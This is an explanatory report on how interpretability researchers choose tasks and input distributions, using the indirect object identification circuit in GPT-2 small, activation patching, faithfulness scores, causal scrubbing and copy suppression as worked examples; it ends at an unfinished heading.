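# Choosing tasks and representative input distributions for interpretability studies

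## What an interpretability study is and where its inputs enter

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process sets. Nobody writes down the steps the network follows, and looking at the weights does not reveal them. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside such networks. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare one strand of it, mechanistic interpretability, to turning compiled binaries back into readable source code.

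Interpretability studies usually explain one specific thing a network does, called the task, rather than the whole network. Researchers run the network on a set of inputs where it performs the task and measure which internal parts matter. The input distribution is this set of inputs together with how often each kind occurs in it. Researchers choose both the task and the input distribution, and the measurements depend on both.

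### What a transformer computes

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in a text and gives a score to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model first converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as doing no processing itself. Each layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

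A layer has two parts, a group of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads work in parallel and are the only part that moves information between positions. For each position, a head computes how strongly to draw on that position and on each earlier one (its attention pattern), then copies a transformed part of the information there. The MLP is a small network of neurons that transforms the vector at each position separately.

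After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns logits into probabilities, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Because the heads' outputs are added together, a researcher can replace one head's contribution, let the later layers recompute, and see how the logits change. Most of what follows relies on this procedure.

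### The running example: indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, tiny by present standards. The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious wrong one is "John", the subject. The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI, and its appeal was that a short procedure solves it:

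1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Drop the name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

To get many such prompts, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates with slots, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". They filled the slots at random, with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Each template also has a second version with the first two names swapped. Every filler word is a single token, so prompts from the same template line up position by position.

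Their main measure is the logit difference. For a prompt x,

LD(x) = logit of the right answer on x − logit of the wrong answer on x.

The logit difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive value means the model gives the right name a higher probability. Across 100,000 generated prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name a higher probability 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

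But the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. The rest went to other continuations, which the logit difference ignores. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, count this as an advantage, because parts of the model that make any name likely raise both logits, and their effects cancel out in the difference. The measure therefore narrows the task to which of the two names the model prefers, and leaves out how the model arrives at a name at all.

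### Activation patching and ablation

An activation is the output of some component on a particular input. Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. *PatchLens* (2026) sets out the procedure with two prompts and three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations. The model answers "Paris".
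2. Run it on a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The model answers "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved one.

If the answer in the third run shifts towards "Paris", the overwritten activation carried information that separates the two prompts. Researchers repeat the third run for every layer, position or head of interest to map where that information sits.

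The map shows only the parts of the model that handle what differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates the parts that handle the landmark. Swapping in an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate the parts that register the language, and might miss the parts that recall the fact. The matched input that supplies the replacement values is the contrast input, which many papers call the corrupted input.

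The direction in which activations are copied can also affect the results. Copying them from the contrast input into the run on the original prompt shows which components the model needs for its answer. Copying them from the original into the contrast run shows which components are enough to restore the answer. If either of two heads can do the same job, breaking one changes nothing because the other still works, while restoring either one brings the answer back. If the job requires both heads, breaking either one removes the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

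Ablation is the broader technique of removing a component's contribution. The crudest way is to set its output to zero. Wang and colleagues tried this and got noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers rely on the component's usual average output. They switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. A third option is activation patching, which replaces the output with the component's output on another single input.

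Mean ablation erases whatever varies across the reference set and keeps whatever stays constant. Wang and colleagues built their reference set by filling the IOI templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". If they had averaged over the IOI prompts themselves, where one name always occurs twice, the average activation would still have contained the information that a name repeats, which is half the solution.

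### The IOI circuit

A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a behaviour. Wang and colleagues found theirs by working backwards with path patching, a narrower form of patching that changes only the signal one head sends to chosen later components. They first looked for heads that act directly on the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input.

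The abstract that ICLR lists for *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28 attention heads, but the full paper gives 26 and names each one. This report uses 26.

| Head type | Heads | Job in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", store the fact that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal the repeat and its position |
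| Induction | 4 | Give the same signal by another route, using what the previous token heads stored |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last word, pick up the signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy a name to the output when the name movers are out of action |

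The first four types find the repeated name and exclude it, and the name movers output the other one. The last two types are not part of the three-step procedure. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they switched off all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They guess that the negative heads help the model hedge and so avoid heavy penalties in training when it is wrong.

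Such work can be detailed enough to show what information one group of heads passes to another. The S-inhibition heads could turn the name movers away from "John" by passing on either the name itself or its position. Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of these heads from prompts with the first two names swapped, which made the position signal wrong but left the name signal right. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John" on average. When they replaced only the name signal with a random one, the average fell only to 2.45, which shows that the position signal has the larger effect.

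The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads (18%), but it includes each head only at particular positions, which amounts to 1.1% of all head-position pairs. It leaves out the MLPs, which run as normal in every test of the circuit. Switching off all the MLPs after the first layer lowers the model's average logit difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore describes how attention heads route the names, given working MLPs.

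### Faithfulness, and the averages behind it

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether what remains still behaves like the full model. The usual score is faithfulness:

Faithfulness = average LD of the circuit alone ÷ average LD of the full model,

with 1 as the ideal. Wang and colleagues report a gap of 0.46 between the two averages. Set against the full model's 3.56, that puts the circuit at 87% of the model's performance. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, first subtract from both averages the logit difference that remains when every component is ablated. A score of 0 then means that the circuit recovers nothing.

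An invented example with two prompts shows how the score works:

| | Full model's LD | Circuit's LD |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Prompt 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.25 |

Faithfulness is 2.25 ÷ 2.5 = 0.90 overall, but 0.75 on the first prompt and 1.5 on the second. The overall figure is close to 1 because the two errors partly cancel. If prompts of the first kind are three times as common as prompts of the second kind, the average becomes 3.25 for the model and 2.625 for the circuit. Faithfulness then falls to 0.81, even though only the mix of inputs has changed.

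The real IOI circuit has the same problem. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored it on each prompt separately and found that the scores varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Its score was consistently higher when the two names appeared in one order than in the other. The score also rose with the number of three-name sentences used to compute the mean for ablation, and it was higher when Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt before averaging.

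*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate IOI circuit for each prompt that a model gets right and compares the circuits by how many parts they share. The circuits fall into groups according to prompt format. If that holds generally, a single circuit for the whole task combines the circuits for different formats, and the result depends on which formats the researchers included and in what proportion.

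Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, examined the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the 26-head IOI circuit scored 0.956 on faithfulness and matched the model's choice on 99.5% of the prompts that the model answers correctly, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Because there are only two names to choose between, the circuit usually gives the right answer where the model gives the wrong one. Errors are rare in this task (225 in a test set of 26,000 prompts), so they barely affect an average over all prompts. Their rarity doesn't fully explain the gap, which also appeared on a set of science questions where 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors. There, a small circuit in another model preserved 80.3% of correct choices and 54.4% of wrong ones. For IOI, restoring some of the heads that the circuit leaves out,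 at chosen positions, raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% with almost no loss on the correct prompts. The original circuit therefore explains GPT-2 small's correct answers much better than its overall behavior on the task.

Other figures in the IOI study are also averages. Wang and colleagues report that name movers place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name across generated prompts. Each path patching result is a mean over more than 200 pairs of an IOI prompt and a three-name prompt. Even the replacement values in a mean ablation are averages over a chosen set of sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda state the consequence, which is that patching results give no information about the model's behaviour outside the prompt distributions that produced them.

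### The researcher's choices, and two senses of "representative"

Zhang and colleagues define a task as a distribution over prompts, a rule that determines the right answer to each, and a measure of success. Mueller and colleagues add that the contrast input largely defines the task. They point out that if the contrast input replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which differs from producing the right name unprompted.

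A researcher makes five decisions about inputs. The first is the scope of the claim, which could cover a few sentence frames, a kind of sentence in ordinary English, or any text the model is given. The second is which behaviour to explain, and the third is which prompts will represent it. The fourth is which contrast inputs to match to those prompts, since the contrast determines which differences an experiment can detect. The fifth is which other inputs to test the finished explanation on. Wang and colleagues made a claim about GPT-2 small on sentences from their generator, used 15 templates for the prompts, and used three-name sentences as the contrast. They also tested some of the heads on random tokens and the whole model on sentences with an extra name.

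Discussions of these decisions often focus on whether the inputs are "representative", a word with two meanings. It can mean that the prompts represent the task. Every IOI prompt has two people with one-token English first names, one of whom is named twice. Ordinary English also has pronouns, surnames, third parties and indirect objects whose names have already come up several times. A researcher can test whether an explanation built on the 15 templates also holds for more varied sentences of the same kind.

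Representativeness can also mean that the task represents what the model does in general. Wang and colleagues make a modest version of this claim when they compare their study of indirect object identification (IOI) to work on model organisms in biology, where close study of one species teaches lessons about others. More IOI sentences cannot settle whether they are right, because even a flawless sample of every indirect object in English would not show whether the same model recalls a fact or continues a story using a similarly small set of heads with nameable jobs. Only studies of other tasks can provide evidence about that. Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark with this in mind. They chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them heavily, and two kinds of multiple-choice question because researchers had hardly studied them. Their concern was that a field that keeps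 returning to the same tasks may end up with methods tuned to narrow distributions.

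## Deciding which inputs the explanation must cover

The IOI study covered one family of templates. Other studies cover a single prompt, a domain such as arithmetic or Python code, or all the model's training text. A wider scope supports a stronger claim, but the explanation then has to account for more behaviour.

| Inputs covered | What the researcher can claim | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | These steps produced this answer | No evidence on how often the model uses the same steps |
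| One family of templates | On average, these components do the task on sentences of this form | The components may have other jobs that the templates never trigger |
| One domain | These components handle this kind of text | Several mechanisms to separate, and other domains still untested |
| The whole training distribution | This is the component's main job | Far more behaviour to explain, and rare tasks barely affect the averages |

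### One prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, take the narrowest option. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and their method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. The steps are made of features rather than neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that in many cases matches a concept a person can name. Researchers build the graph as follows:

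1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs with only a few features active at a time.
2. Run the model on the chosen prompt with the transcoder in place of the MLPs, and add a fixed correction for everything the transcoder gets wrong. Hold all attention patterns at the values they have on this prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later feature and to the logits.
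4. Remove the features and connections that contribute least to the answer.

With the attention patterns fixed, the effects add up. The effect of feature s on feature t is

effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t,

and the total input to t is the sum of all the effects that reach it.

One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through features for the word, then through features that promote its first letter in the right place, and then to the output. Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym.

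The correction in step 2 guarantees that the graph's output matches the model's exactly, so the match isn't evidence for the graph. Without the correction, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded tokens that the model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. The evidence for the graph comes from experiments in which Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature's activation in the original model and checked whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted. The changes mostly matched the predictions in direction and pattern. Ameisen and colleagues compare the method to approximating a curve near a single point, which gets less accurate farther from that point.

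The graph for even one prompt can have millions of connections before pruning. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour, but it can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The original method also couldn't explain why the model attends where it does. For example, "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which they had fixed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later added an account of attention patterns to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the method in joint work on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

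### From one prompt to a family or a domain

A single graph can't show whether the model would use the same steps if the sentence were reworded. Researchers can check this by tracing many prompts separately, as *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* does for indirect object identification (IOI). Its method needs one run of the model per prompt and no transcoder or contrast input. The traced circuit depends strongly on the order of the two names in GPT-2 small, but more on small changes of wording in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size.

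The same study extends IOI to four languages. The models reuse many of the same components across languages, but the signals those components receive are often specific to one language. A claim about which heads take part could therefore hold for all four languages, while a claim about what those heads respond to holds only for English. Researchers who want to cover more inputs may have to accept a less detailed explanation.

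A whole domain includes more varied inputs. A study of arithmetic must cover different operations, number lengths and ways of writing an expression, and a component that matters for one may be inactive for another. Even a researcher who covers the whole domain can be wrong about the components, because the same heads and neurons also process every other kind of text, a problem that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has run into.

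### Olah's case against narrow explanations

Olah described it in 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He was replying to a post about the simplest transformers, which have one layer of attention heads and no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues had described such models in terms of skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". The post's author objected that these rules interfere with one another, because a head that attends more to one token attends less to the others.

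The author's example was a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The letter after "Q" depends on both of the first two letters, and either one alone leaves T and F equally likely. No sum of skip-trigrams can therefore get all four strings right, but a one-layer transformer with two heads can. The author concluded that researchers can't hope to understand a model without reference to its input distribution and should build their methods around that dependence.

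Olah agreed that researchers should use data, since it is easier to reverse engineer a program after watching it run. But he wants to know whether models will be safe on inputs unlike those anyone has studied. One of his biggest worries is an explanation that holds on a narrow distribution and fails elsewhere, which worries him more than one that is general but incomplete.

His main evidence was a study of how language models do arithmetic, which he did in Anthropic's early days using only arithmetic expressions. He immediately saw patterns and began to form partial explanations, but they no longer held when he went back to the full training distribution. All the components he thought he understood also did other things, which were often their main function. He admits that the study was casual, and he never published it in a form that others could check, so it shows that this failure can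 happen but not how often.

An invented example shows how a head can look entirely different in a narrow study. Suppose a head adds 2.0 logits to the right answer on 1 token in 10,000, where the task occurs, and 0.5 logits on 1 token in 100, where it does another job. Its average effect per token of ordinary text is

- from the task: 2.0 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0002
- from the other job: 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.005

The task accounts for about 4% (0.0002 ÷ 0.0052) of the head's total effect. A researcher who uses only task prompts will see a strong effect of 2.0 on every prompt and miss the other 96%. Using only ordinary text, the researcher may miss the task instead, because a random sample of 10,000 tokens contains one instance of it on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

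Olah explains the difference between general and narrow explanations with an analogy from biology. Proteins differ in how strongly they tend to bind to other proteins, and one that binds much more strongly can block a weaker one. A "global story" lists these strengths, called binding affinities, while an "on-distribution story" lists which proteins block which others in practice. The second list omits pairs of proteins that never normally occur together, but their affinities can still be used to predict which would block the other.

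A researcher can also turn the global explanation into a local one by keeping only the proteins that occur together, but can't recover the affinities from the list of blocks. In a transformer, the attention scores that a head would give to any pair of tokens correspond to the affinities.

Olah also points out that a global account has its own drawback, because it includes everything the model would do, useful or not. Elhage and colleagues found that a head that makes "mind" likely after "keep … in" and "bay" likely after "keep … at" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay", a useless phrase. Identifying that last effect as a bug requires either the model's training text or knowledge of English. Ameisen and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to read their transcoder's weights directly instead of tracing one prompt. The weights apply to every prompt, but they are often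 harder to interpret because of interference, in which features have connections that play no useful part on real text. The researchers were still able to use the weights to study the addition of small numbers.

### Superposition and two kinds of mistake

Components probably have several jobs because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons and the features have to share components. Most of these features are inactive on a narrow distribution, so a shared component seems to have one purpose. That simple description fails on wider text, where the other features become active. Olah expects that in a real language model, many other circuits will overlap with the one a researcher is studying. He suspects that arithmetic has a neat explanation, but that nobody will find it without first dealing with superposition.

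In the same discussion, he distinguishes this from the milder mistake of describing a neuron's single feature too narrowly. For example, a researcher might decide that a neuron detects golden retrievers when it detects floppy ears on several breeds of dog. Wider data corrects the description, and much of the original work still holds. But if a neuron that seemed to detect numbers divisible by seven mostly responds to unrelated things in other text, a circuit built around it is much less trustworthy.

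The distinction matters for induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Another participant in the discussion argued that these too had been explained on one distribution, although repeated text is far more common than IOI sentences, and that they do an unknown amount of other work. Olah replied that most induction heads are at least mainly induction heads. He based this on looking informally at many random examples and said he had not tested it rigorously. He also thinks that a component with one dominant job is good enough for most circuit analysis, because its other jobs will interfere only slightly. On this view, a researcher needs to know whether the job under study is the component's main one, even if it has others.

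### Narrow studies and toy models

Olah doesn't want researchers to abandon narrow distributions. He said restricting the inputs allows a lot of progress on that kind of understanding, and that his concerns might be misplaced. Wang and colleagues could trace 26 heads through a whole task partly because every sentence had the same few parts in known positions. They could not have run the same experiments on random web text, which has no fixed right answer or matching positions to patch.

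Some questions are also about narrow behaviour. If a model gives a strange answer to one kind of request, a developer needs to know what happens on those requests. A participant from Redwood Research, where the IOI study was done, made this point in the discussion, but added that the explanation will probably have to refer to the model's behaviour on broader text. A head may act strangely on a few inputs because it is doing something useful on most others.

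The same participant, using IOI as an example, asked whether studying a real model on a narrow distribution is any better than training a small toy model on that distribution and explaining the toy. The participant had skimmed somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 passages of web text and thought the exact IOI task was not central to it. Training on such text puts little pressure on a real model to become good at precisely that task.

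Olah said he might prefer a toy model trained only on the narrow task to a real model studied on narrow inputs. A researcher can study the toy model's whole training distribution, so no hidden function will turn up on wider text. The toy model may also have enough spare capacity to avoid superposition. How much it reveals about real models is uncertain, but that uncertainty is obvious, whereas a researcher studying a real model on narrow inputs may not know that the explanation is misleading.

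In later work on IOI, researchers trained small attention-only transformers from scratch on a symbolic version of the task, and one layer with two heads was enough to solve it perfectly. This circuit is much simpler than the 26 heads of seven types found in GPT-2 small, but it can't explain why GPT-2 small has backup heads, or heads that lower the score of the right name. A toy model is better for learning how a transformer could solve a task, but learning how GPT-2 small solves it requires studying GPT-2 small and checking what its components do on inputs outside the task.

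### Causal scrubbing

Some of Olah's criticism was aimed at work based on causal scrubbing, a method that Redwood researchers published in 2022 for testing an explanation. It makes the role of the dataset explicit. The researcher first writes down which parts of the model matter and which property of the input each part's output depends on. The test then replaces activations in every way that the explanation says should make no difference:

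1. Take an input from the dataset.
2. For each part that matters, pick another input from the dataset that agrees on the stated property, and use the part's activation from that input. The method applies the same rule to the earlier parts that feed into it.
3. For each part that supposedly doesn't matter, use its activation from a random input in the dataset.
4. Average the model's performance over many inputs and compare it with the original average.

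Suppose the explanation is that a duplicate token head outputs only the position where the repeated name first occurred. Then its activation on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be interchangeable with its activation on "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Gary gave a drink to". If swapping the two lowers the logit difference, the head also outputs other information that the model uses.

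The dataset supplies both the replacement activations and the inputs that the test averages over. As with patching, the test can't detect a head's response to anything that stays the same across the dataset, such as the language. Passing it therefore supports the explanation only on that dataset. A wider dataset can give a more general result, but the researcher then has to state what each part does on all of it.

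Causal scrubbing can be a hard test to pass even on narrow data. When a Redwood researcher applied it to the IOI circuit, with the MLPs left free on every path, the average logit difference fell to 1.85, about half the original. In a stricter version that kept only direct interactions between the heads inside the circuit, it fell to 22% of the original. Under Wang and colleagues' mean ablation, the circuit had kept 87%. Causal scrubbing is harder to pass because each head has to depend only on the stated property, whereas mean ablation leaves the heads inside the circuit unchanged.

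### Copy suppression: from a narrow oddity to a general job

The two negative name movers in the IOI circuit lower the logit of the correct name, which makes no sense if their function is to help with IOI. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of them, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, does across general text. The text came from OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the web pages GPT-2 was trained on.

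They found that the head mainly suppresses naive copying. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", a word already in the text. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In IOI, the name movers predict "Mary", which is also already in the text, so the head lowers its logit too. The head looks like a mistake on this task because "Mary" is the right answer.

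McDougall and colleagues tested this in three ways. They began with behaviour, sampling from the 5% of predictions where the head had the largest effect, which account for half of its total benefit to the model. They counted a case as copy suppression only if

- a word from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted,
- it was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and
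- it was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

80% of the sampled cases met all three conditions.

McDougall and colleagues then examined the head's weights, which don't depend on any choice of prompts. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten tokens the head suppresses most. In a simplified setting, for 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head's strongest match when the model is predicting a token is to an earlier copy of that token. They caution that this setting doesn't fully represent how the head works in practice.

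Their last test was an ablation that removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They let the head draw only on tokens that the model was already predicting strongly, and only lower the logits of those tokens. They measured the damage with KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and compared it with the damage from removing the head's direct effect on the output altogether:

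effect explained = 1 − (average KL with only copy suppression left ÷ average KL with the head's effect removed)

The result was 76.9% across OpenWebText and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head matters most. KL divergence is never negative, so errors on different tokens can't cancel out the way they can when researchers average logit differences.

The finding also explains behaviour outside IOI. Earlier researchers had found heads that lower the score of the expected next token in repeated sequences, and on repeated random tokens this head does so more strongly than any other in GPT-2 small. Calling it a "negative name mover" was an example of the golden retriever mistake, because the name was too narrow for the head's general function. Knowing that function also helped explain a result on the original task. When Wang and colleagues switched off the name movers, the logit difference barely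 fell. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads, which have less to suppress once the name movers stop predicting the right name.

This is good evidence that researchers can explain a component over a whole training distribution, but it covers only one of 144 heads. McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly, and they found signs of copy suppression in other models without working out the mechanism there. The IOI circuit also doesn't show how many of its other 25 heads would still fit their descriptions on general text.

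An explanation can also score well on general text but miss a rare task. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in logits, so large effects get extra weight. In the invented example above, squaring the effects raises the task's share from 4% to about 14%. An explanation that described only what the head usually does would still score around 86%. A researcher who needs to know about a rare behaviour has to test it separately.

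## Choosing the behaviour and the case for algorithmic tasks

In 2022, Wang and colleagues published a post alongside their study of indirect object identification (IOI), explaining how they picked the task. They wanted to study a real language model rather than a toy one, partly to find out whether mechanistic interpretability could work at all on large models. Because a real model has many other behaviours that complicate the analysis, they looked for a task that would be easy to explain, and they expected algorithmic tasks to be easiest.

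An algorithmic task has a right answer that follows from a short sequence of discrete steps that can be written down, like the three steps of IOI. A model solves a heuristic task by adding up many loose statistical associations, none of which determines the answer alone. For example, to predict whether a film review will end in a recommendation, it can combine weak evidence from "superb", "dull", and hundreds of other words and phrases.

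### The argument for algorithmic tasks

A model that does IOI in steps must identify the repeated name before it can exclude it. Some part of the model must store this intermediate result, and a later part must read it. Wang and colleagues thought discrete steps made a model more likely to have discrete components, which a researcher could find and name. For the film review, there may be no intermediate result, only small contributions from most of the model.

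An algorithmic task makes discrete components more likely but doesn't guarantee them, because training doesn't reward a model for keeping its steps separate. Even in the IOI circuit, each main type of head includes several heads that seem to do the same job. Wang and colleagues also struggled to explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, because many components each contribute a little. They suspect that most behaviours of language models are spread across many components in this way.

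They also expected algorithmic tasks to be more coherent, meaning that one circuit produces most of the model's behaviour on all the prompts. Coherence matters because researchers usually average their results over prompts. Suppose head A adds 2.0 logits to the right answer on half the prompts and nothing on the rest, while head B does the reverse. Each head has an average effect of 1.0, the same as if both added 1.0 on every prompt, so researchers can't tell from the averages whether the model has one circuit or two.

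A researcher has to choose the task before finding out whether it is coherent, and IOI itself may not be. The logit difference had a standard deviation of about 40% of its average, or roughly 1.4 logits, and Wang and colleagues had no good explanation for this. They thought the model probably used subtly different circuits for different templates, and that they had found the one that was most active overall. One of them suggested that the object could matter. After "Elizabeth decided to give a bone to", the model might predict "a dog", whereas "a kiss" makes a person's name more likely. Other components that process the object's meaning might then interfere with the circuit. A single circuit that works more strongly on some prompts would also produce the variation, but later researchers who traced prompts one at a time did find different circuits for different formats.

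For an algorithmic task, a template and a rule can produce any number of prompts with known right answers. Researchers can also easily write matching prompts that lack the feature under study, such as the three-name sentences for IOI. Patching in activations from those prompts should lower the model's probability for "Mary" if the patched activations matter for the task. A researcher can make this prediction in advance and learn something if it fails. By contrast, deleting "superb" from a film review leaves many other cues, so nobody can say how much the model's answer should change.

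This advantage depends only on the task, so it holds whatever is inside the model. Discrete components and coherence, by contrast, are predictions about the network, and studies of other tasks have found evidence both for and against them.

### What to look for in a task

The IOI researchers at Redwood Research soon needed more behaviours to study, and they asked the public for suggestions in *Help out Redwood Research’s interpretability team by finding heuristics*. By a heuristic they meant a short rule that a person can state, so most of the tasks they wanted were algorithmic in the sense used here. They asked for behaviours that

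- occur in the model's training text,
- follow a simple rule, ideally one that a short Python function can apply, and
- are within the ability of GPT-2 small.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gave similar advice to newcomers soon after the IOI study came out. He added that the answer should be a single token and that there should be two natural candidates for it, one right and one wrong. Each criterion makes the work easier but excludes some behaviours.

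| Criterion | What the researcher gains | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| A short rule gives the answer | Right answers for any number of prompts, and a first guess at the mechanism | Problems that nobody can write a program for |
| The answer is one token | One prediction to explain | Essays, plans and long calculations |
| There are two natural candidates | A logit difference, in which anything that raises both candidates cancels out | Open-ended questions |
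| It is common in training text | A model that had good reason to learn it | Rare behaviours, including dangerous ones |
| A small model can do it | Fewer components to search and quicker experiments | Abilities that only larger models have |

Redwood's ideal was a behaviour that a regular expression (a text search pattern) could pick out of the training text, even if the pattern wasn't right every time. Researchers could then study real examples in their natural proportions instead of relying on templates.

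Redwood also used a lenient standard for success. The model only had to give the expected answer enough probability, even if it ranked another answer first. Patching usually requires better performance than that, because if the logit difference is already close to zero, removing a useful component can't lower it much.

Nanda recommends starting with the smallest model that can do the task, since explaining a small model should make a larger one easier to analyse. He also advises researchers to test the behaviour thoroughly before studying the model's internals, by varying the prompts, finding out what makes the model fail, and thinking about how a transformer could carry out the task. These tests take little effort, and they can show that the model isn't doing what the researcher assumed before the study goes on to explain the wrong behaviour.

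### Screening three candidates

IOI, three-letter acronyms and factual recall have all attracted interpretability researchers, but they meet these criteria to different degrees.

| | IOI | Three-letter acronyms | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | No, each fact has to be looked up |
| One-token answer | Yes, if the names are chosen for it | Often not | For many facts |
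| Two natural candidates | Yes | No obvious wrong answer | The researcher must choose a wrong answer |
| Common in training text | Yes, but hard to search for | Yes, and easy to search for | Depends on the fact |
| GPT-2 small succeeds | Yes | Yes | On some facts |

IOI does well on every criterion except ease of searching, because no simple pattern picks out exactly those sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Redwood and Nanda both considered the task common in training text, although the Redwood participant in the discussion with Olah later doubted that the exact task was central to that text.

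Acronyms are easier to find. In one of Nanda's examples, a sentence introduces "the Ringmaster Friendship Union" and then opens a bracket, and the model should write "RFU". Searching for a run of capitalised words followed by a bracket finds many real cases, and the first letters of those words usually give the answer. Redwood rated acronyms and induction (continuing a repeated sequence) as the tasks that best fitted its criteria, ahead of IOI.

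Answers to acronym tasks are hard to measure. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which uses published circuit studies as replication exercises, describes the acronym task as predicting several consecutive tokens. If each letter of "RFU" is its own token, a researcher has three predictions to explain, and the later ones also depend on the letters already written. The number of tokens can also vary. In Ameisen and colleagues' example, the model completed "(N" with "DAG" as one token. A researcher would have to choose acronyms that split into tokens in the same way, then pick a wrong letter to compare with each right one.

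Factual recall meets the fewest criteria. No short rule produces a person's mother tongue from their name, so the right answers have to come from a list of facts. Recall also seems to depend on MLPs, which Nanda considered much harder to reverse engineer than attention heads.

The model may not be recalling a fact at all. GPT-2 completes "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is" with "French", which is correct, since she was a French actress. But Nanda warns that the model could have learned a skip-trigram that makes "French" likely whenever "Darrieux" came earlier and the current word is "is". It could also be guessing from how French the name looks. A researcher can test for these alternatives by changing the prompt:

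1. Keep the name and change the question, as in "Danielle Darrieux's profession is". If "French" remains just as likely, the model is ignoring what the sentence asks.
2. Keep the question and invent a French-looking name. If the model is equally confident, it doesn't need to know anything about the person.
3. Use a real person whose name is misleading. Joseph Conrad's name looks English, but his mother tongue was Polish.

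If a model fails these tests, its behaviour is still worth explaining, but the task is a heuristic one, associating names with languages. For a study of actual recall, Nanda suggested trying a range of facts and choosing one that looks easy to trace. This is sensible for a first project, but the chosen fact will probably be easier to explain than most.

### The streetlight objection

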